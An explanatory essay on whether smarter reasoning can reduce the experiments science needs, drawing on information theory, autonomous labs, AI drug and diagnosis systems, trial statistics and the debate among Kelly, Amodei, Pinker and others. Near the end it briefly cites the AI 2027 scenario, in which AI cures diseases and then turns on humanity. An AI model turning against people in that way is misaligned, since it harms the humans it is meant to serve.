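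Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the repeats. This shows how an agent could have found the system without the Copenhagen drafts, but earlier knowledge may still have influenced where it looked. The dispute matters more for how much credit Claude deserves than for whether existing data contained the discovery, since the Copenhagen team also drew on existing sequences and the 2022 records.

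Neither team had published what ART does. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and again found small RNAs, but Perfil reports that they had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. Amodei suggested ART might be a new way to edit genes. Its function was still unknown in early October, and Anthropic still described it as unknown on its page after an update on 28 October.

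The history of CRISPR shows that a reasoner can reach the right hypothesis largely from existing sequence data. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues reported its odd repeats in 1987. In 2005 three groups compared the stretches of DNA between the repeats with known sequences, found that many matched viruses, and suggested that CRISPR might protect bacteria. Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues confirmed this in 2007 by exposing bacteria to viruses and testing which ones became resistant. A cleverer reasoner might similarly find a good hypothesis about ART in today's databases, so the fact that ART's function is unknown doesn't prove that the data hold no more clues.

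Guessing a system's function from similar systems is risky, however. Retrons are bacterial defence systems that also contain a reverse transcriptase. In the retrons biologists had studied earlier, short pieces of DNA block a toxin until a virus attacks. UA.News' *Scientists discover retrons in which DNA triggers a bacterial toxin* describes a type in which the DNA instead switches on production of the toxin. Researchers had suspected that these retrons might not work, because standard methods didn't detect their DNA. They found the DNA by recording what happened inside living bacteria before and after infection.

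## How much intelligence can save on experiments

Finding out what ART does will take new experiments, but how many depends partly on how well people choose them. Premise 5 is consistent with needing ten experiments or ten thousand to get the missing evidence, and the pace of discovery depends heavily on that number.

### Choosing the next test

Suppose a drug works only above some threshold dose, and a laboratory has prepared 1,000 doses of increasing strength. A technician who starts with the weakest dose and works upwards will need about 500 tests on average to find the threshold. One who starts with the middle dose can rule out half of the doses with a single test. Repeating this with the doses that remain will find the threshold in about 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

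In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a general measure of how much an experiment should teach us. Let θ be the unknown quantity, *y* the result of an experiment *e*, and H our uncertainty in bits. The *expected information gain* is

EIG(*e*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *y*)],

where E is the average over the results the experiment might give. Dose 500 is equally likely to work or fail, so testing it first gains one bit, the most that any yes-or-no test can provide. Testing dose 1 first gains only about 0.011 bits, because it will almost certainly fail.

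Lindley's measure is the mutual information between the result and the unknown quantity. The data processing inequality implies that no analysis of the result can increase this information. But a reasoner can choose which experiment to run, and here a good choice yields almost ninety times as much information as a bad one.

This saving depends on the doses having an order. If just one of 1,000 unrelated molecules works, the first test yields the same expected 0.011 bits of information whichever molecule is chosen, and the search takes about 500 tests on average, as with the silent safe. A chemist could still reduce the number of tests by mixing 500 of the molecules in one tube, provided they don't interfere with each other.

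Noise also reduces the saving. If each result is wrong 10% of the time, it carries at most 0.53 bits of information, and finding the threshold with near certainty takes at least 19 tests on average. If results are wrong 45% of the time, each carries about 0.007 bits. Choosing every dose perfectly would still take far fewer tests than working upwards through the doses, but the average couldn't fall much below 1,400.

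The measure also covers only hypotheses that somebody has thought of. When Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method, they could run plenty of experiments but lacked a good enough idea to test.

Often the best experiment is one for which two explanations predict different results. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes researchers studying how a sugar-like molecule called 2-DG changes T cells, a type of immune cell. 2-DG both restricts a cell's energy supply and disrupts glycosylation, the attachment of sugars to proteins, and either effect could have caused the change. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro suggested adding mannose, a sugar that restores glycosylation. If the change then disappears, the disrupted glycosylation was probably responsible. The researchers thought suggestions like this could save many months of unnecessary tests, but they did not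 measure the time saved.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that the software bases its choices on a model of what it has learned so far, then turns them into instructions for the robots.

A test of one such system, CAMEO, gives a rare measurement of how many experiments good choices can save. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes CAMEO as an autonomous system that explores how a material's composition affects its structure and properties. In 2020 Gilad Kusne and colleagues used it to search 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium for the one whose optical properties changed most when it switched between a glassy and a crystalline state. CAMEO found it in 19 rounds, which took about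 10 hours instead of an estimated 90. The researchers had already made all the samples, so CAMEO reduced the number of measurements but not the work of sample preparation.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells rather than inside living cells. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston and asked it to find the cheapest recipe for a fluorescent test protein (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, 2026). The robots tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to design the next. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

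Those experiments, though numerous, covered only a tiny share of the possible mixtures. Even 20 ingredients at five concentrations each would make about 95 trillion. GPT-5 also showed some skill in choosing among them. Before it had seen the published recipe, it suggested ribose and several other ingredients that were important to that recipe's low cost.

Besides refilling the machines, people wrote the robots' protocols. When repeated tests of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, they adjusted the stock solutions until the typical variation fell to 17%. Halfway through, they gave GPT-5 web access, data analysis tools and the published recipe, and its results improved sharply. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract at that point, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out.

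The cost per litre fell from about $1,680 to $1,280, mostly because the laboratory's standard set-up used less cell extract and DNA than the published recipe did. Those two account for most of the cost, and GPT-5 was varying other ingredients. Getting more protein out of less extract still took a good recipe, but to measure the value of GPT-5's choices, somebody would have to run a conventional optimisation program on the same robots and compare the results.

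OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the savings apply to one protein in one system, and that the work still needed experienced people. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, only six reached amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

Automated chemistry can also go wrong when a machine judges its own results. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. People gave it 58 target compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of the targets, which they believed were new. When a recipe failed, software used the result to choose another. This improved the yield for nine targets, six of which the first recipes had not produced.

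Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had not made any new materials. In many of the predicted crystals, each kind of metal atom had its own fixed positions. In the real samples, different metals were probably scattered over the same positions, which would make them known compounds. A-Lab's automatic analysis had not allowed for this. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that people could analyse the samples more carefully, but defended A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. Faster robots would not have solved the problem, because the same analysis would have misidentified the extra samples too.

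Knowing a subject well isn't enough to work in a laboratory either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study of AI agents that designed, ran and analysed experiments. The study found that agents that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent at laboratory work.

### AI-proposed treatments and diagnoses

Other systems propose experiments and leave people to carry them out. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, uses AI agents to suggest hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Google's researchers asked it which existing drugs might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and specialists reviewed its suggestions. Three of the first five drugs tested slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish, as did one of another three that were more speculative. Four out of eight is a good rate, but many substances that harm cancer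 cells in a dish fail in patients.

Gary Peltz and colleagues at Stanford University used the co-scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring. It proposed three kinds of drug target, and Peltz chose two others himself. Drugs aimed at two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells, while drugs aimed at Peltz's targets did not. This is encouraging, but five targets are too few to show whether the AI chooses targets better than Peltz does.

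A third test involved no new experiments. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before publishing their answer, they asked the co-scientist the same question, and within two days it ranked their explanation first. But the group had already published parts of that explanation, so the system may have had to make only the last connection.

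Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People tested ten of its suggested drugs on such cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed a follow-up experiment and more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from conception to paper submission. Researchers had already considered the same class of drugs for other forms of macular degeneration. Nobody had yet tested whether ripasudil helps patients with the dry form.

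Doctors also choose experiments when they decide which tests to order. In October 2026, Microsoft published a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and requesting tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

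Harsha Nori and colleagues described an earlier version of MAI-DxO in 2025. One part keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another picks the tests that best separate the leading ones, much as one would using Lindley's measure. That version spent about 20% less on tests than physicians did, and about 70% less than the same language model working without this structure. So the model's medical knowledge alone did not make it efficient at choosing tests. But people had already solved the cases, and a program supplied the test results, inventing plausible ones if the original record had none. Neither study shows how the system would do with real patients, who may leave out symptoms, refuse a test or get worse while they wait.

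### The arithmetic of time

Suppose that a research project takes ten years, with six spent on experiments and four on reading, planning and analysis. If all the thinking became instant, the project would still take six years, so it would go only about 1.7 times as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers in 1967. If a share *x* of the work becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the speed-up is

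1/(1 − *x*).

This calculation treats the experiments as fixed, but better thinking can also change which projects people start. If better choices raise the success rate from one project in ten to one in three, the average number of projects needed for each success falls from ten to three.

| | Projects per success | Years per project | Total project-years per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | 100 |
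| Instant thinking | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Better choices | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Both | 3 | 6 | 18 |

With both changes, the same effort produces more than five times as many successes. But each project still takes at least six years, so patients have to wait at least that long for a new drug.

Real drugs take longer and fail more often. BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, and its partners published these averages for trials from 2011 to 2020:

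| Stage | Main purpose | Average time | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | To check safety in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | To look for a benefit in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | To confirm the benefit in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | To get a regulator's approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

A drug took 10.5 years to get from the start of trials to approval, and only about 8% of drugs got that far, so each approval took about 13 attempts. If developers had chosen drugs well enough to double the success rate in phase II, each approval would have taken about six.

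Existing data can help with that choice. As with HDL, inherited differences between people can already provide some of the evidence that an experiment would. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development if human genetics supported the link between its target and the disease.

AI has so far shown clearer benefits in chemistry than in choosing what to treat. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs discovered with AI up to 2023. Of the 24 that had finished phase I, 21 succeeded, far above the usual rate. In phase II, where a drug has to affect the disease, 4 of 10 succeeded. That is a little above the average for all drugs, but with so few drugs the difference could easily be due to chance.

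### Making experiments faster

Kelly's main objection to "thinkism" is that experiments take calendar time. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to him, lists four ways to shorten that time: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many at once, and run the most useful ones first.

Running many at once saves time but takes more tests. Suppose that each test in the dose example takes a month. The technician who halves the range each time needs 10 tests, but has to wait for each result before choosing the next dose. The alternatives are:

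| Plan | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One test at a time, halving the range | 10 | 10 months |
| 31 spaced doses at once, then up to 31 between the two that matter | up to 62 | 2 months |
| All doses but one at once | 999 | 1 month |

Someone with many robots and little time might sensibly choose the second plan. But every plan takes at least a month, and if the question is whether a treatment prevents deaths over five years, a single round of experiments takes five years.

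COVID-19 vaccines show how far money and organisation can shorten testing. In January 2020, Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses. Designing it instantly would have saved at most a few days of the 11 months before the American regulator authorised the vaccine that December. Vaccine development often takes a decade, but Moderna overlapped the stages of testing and gave about 30,000 volunteers the vaccine or a placebo in the final trial. That trial needed a certain number of infections to produce a result, so having more volunteers, and more disease around them, brought the answer sooner.

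Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. HIV researchers once had to wait for patients to develop AIDS or die. In the 1990s they showed that the amount of virus in the blood predicted who would get worse, and trials could then produce results in months. But an early sign can mislead. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they took to be a warning of sudden death. In 1989 investigators halted part of a trial because patients on two of these drugs were dying more than twice as often as those on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

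Simulation is even faster when it works. *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. Kelly's objection also applies to these networks, since people would have to compare them with real cells. A model trained on past measurements, such as AlphaFold 2, can save a laboratory months of work on a protein's structure.

Better instruments may save more than any of these. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute. Many studies that compare thousands of genomes, including those that help drug developers choose targets, would have been unaffordable at the 2001 price. People lowered the price by inventing new chemistry and machines, so intelligence can reduce the cost of experiments even if it can't replace them.

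### The dispute over returns to intelligence

Kelly argues on The Technium that an AI couldn't come up with a working fusion reactor in a day just by thinking about every past nuclear experiment. He is surely right about the day, but most people would be satisfied with a year. The practical disagreement is about how much time and testing a better reasoner could save.

*Think Twice* argues that greater intelligence could sharply reduce the number of experiments needed, because people often overlook what is already available to them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded passenger flight was in 1783. The essay suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what would take a lesser one a thousand. CAMEO achieved a smaller, ninefold reduction in experiments, though only in a search among 177 prepared samples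 with a clear measure of success.

The essay also gives a less convincing example, that radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within the six years of the Second World War. Engineers had built working radar before the war, and the first jet aircraft flew a few days before it began. Most of the money for the atomic bomb went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, so the project is a poor example of what thought can do without equipment.

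In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei asks how much more society would achieve with extra intelligence if everything else stayed the same. He calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence*, much as an economist might ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker but no extra land. He expects limits such as the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, and laws and customs to hold back a very capable AI at first, but thinks it will gradually find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing quicker experiments. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

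Amodei's main reason is that a few tools and techniques, such as gene editing with CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology. He estimates that a major one appears about once a year, and notes that the same scientists often produce several, which he takes as a sign that skill matters a great deal. He guesses that AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. But scientists who make one big discovery also tend to get more money, equipment and students, so their later successes may come partly from being able to run more experiments.

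He also argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs in them barely work. Sample-size calculations support this. A trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to detect the benefit of a drug that cuts the risk of death from 10% to 9%, but only about 430 if the drug cuts it to 5%. A reasoner who found better drugs would therefore need fewer and smaller trials, though these would still have to follow patients for long enough to see who died.

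Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with what happens after a discovery. In Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), AI affects the world in four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and finally the reorganisation of work, which he expects to take decades. He compares this to electricity. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took about 40 years to develop factories laid out around the assembly line, which made full use of electric power. Narayanan allows that some future development, such as AI that improves itself, could break this pattern, though he doesn't think a single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

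This argument is mainly about how quickly people use discoveries, but researchers also have to reorganise their work. GPT-5 could run tens of thousands of tests only because Ginkgo had already built a laboratory that software could operate.

Noah Smith argues that intelligence has diminishing returns because people may already be close to the best possible performance at some tasks. He imagines that Terence Tao would seem superhuman in a conversation about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when asked where to have lunch. Smith expects extra copies of AI to raise productivity, but they would help experimental science much less unless somebody also built more laboratories. He also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who attributes the slow economic effects of AI to governance and other frictions. If she is right, changing the rules could speed up progress without any increase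 in intelligence.

Steven Pinker made his argument about observation and experiment in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander answers with a 2017 joke paper, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. He also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores on any given benchmark. He grants that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

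Benchmark scores don't measure how many experiments a system would need to cure a disease, and some forecasts depend on that number. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discusses one such forecast, *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In one of its scenarios, AI cures most diseases by 2030, before it turns on humanity. At the average pace of the 2010s, a drug that entered trials in 2027 would reach patients in about 2037. The scenario therefore requires much faster testing as well as much better drugs.

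In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but points out that people may not be anywhere near them. He thinks AI could do substantially better than people at recognising patterns and simulating what might happen.

Sotala bases this on research into human expertise, which depends on practice with good feedback. In a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers did not. A forecaster makes similar predictions every day and soon finds out whether they were right, but a parole officer may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner has committed another crime. An AI system could study the past decisions of every parole officer in the country, which no officer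 has time to do. But those records would not show what prisoners who were refused parole would have done if released.
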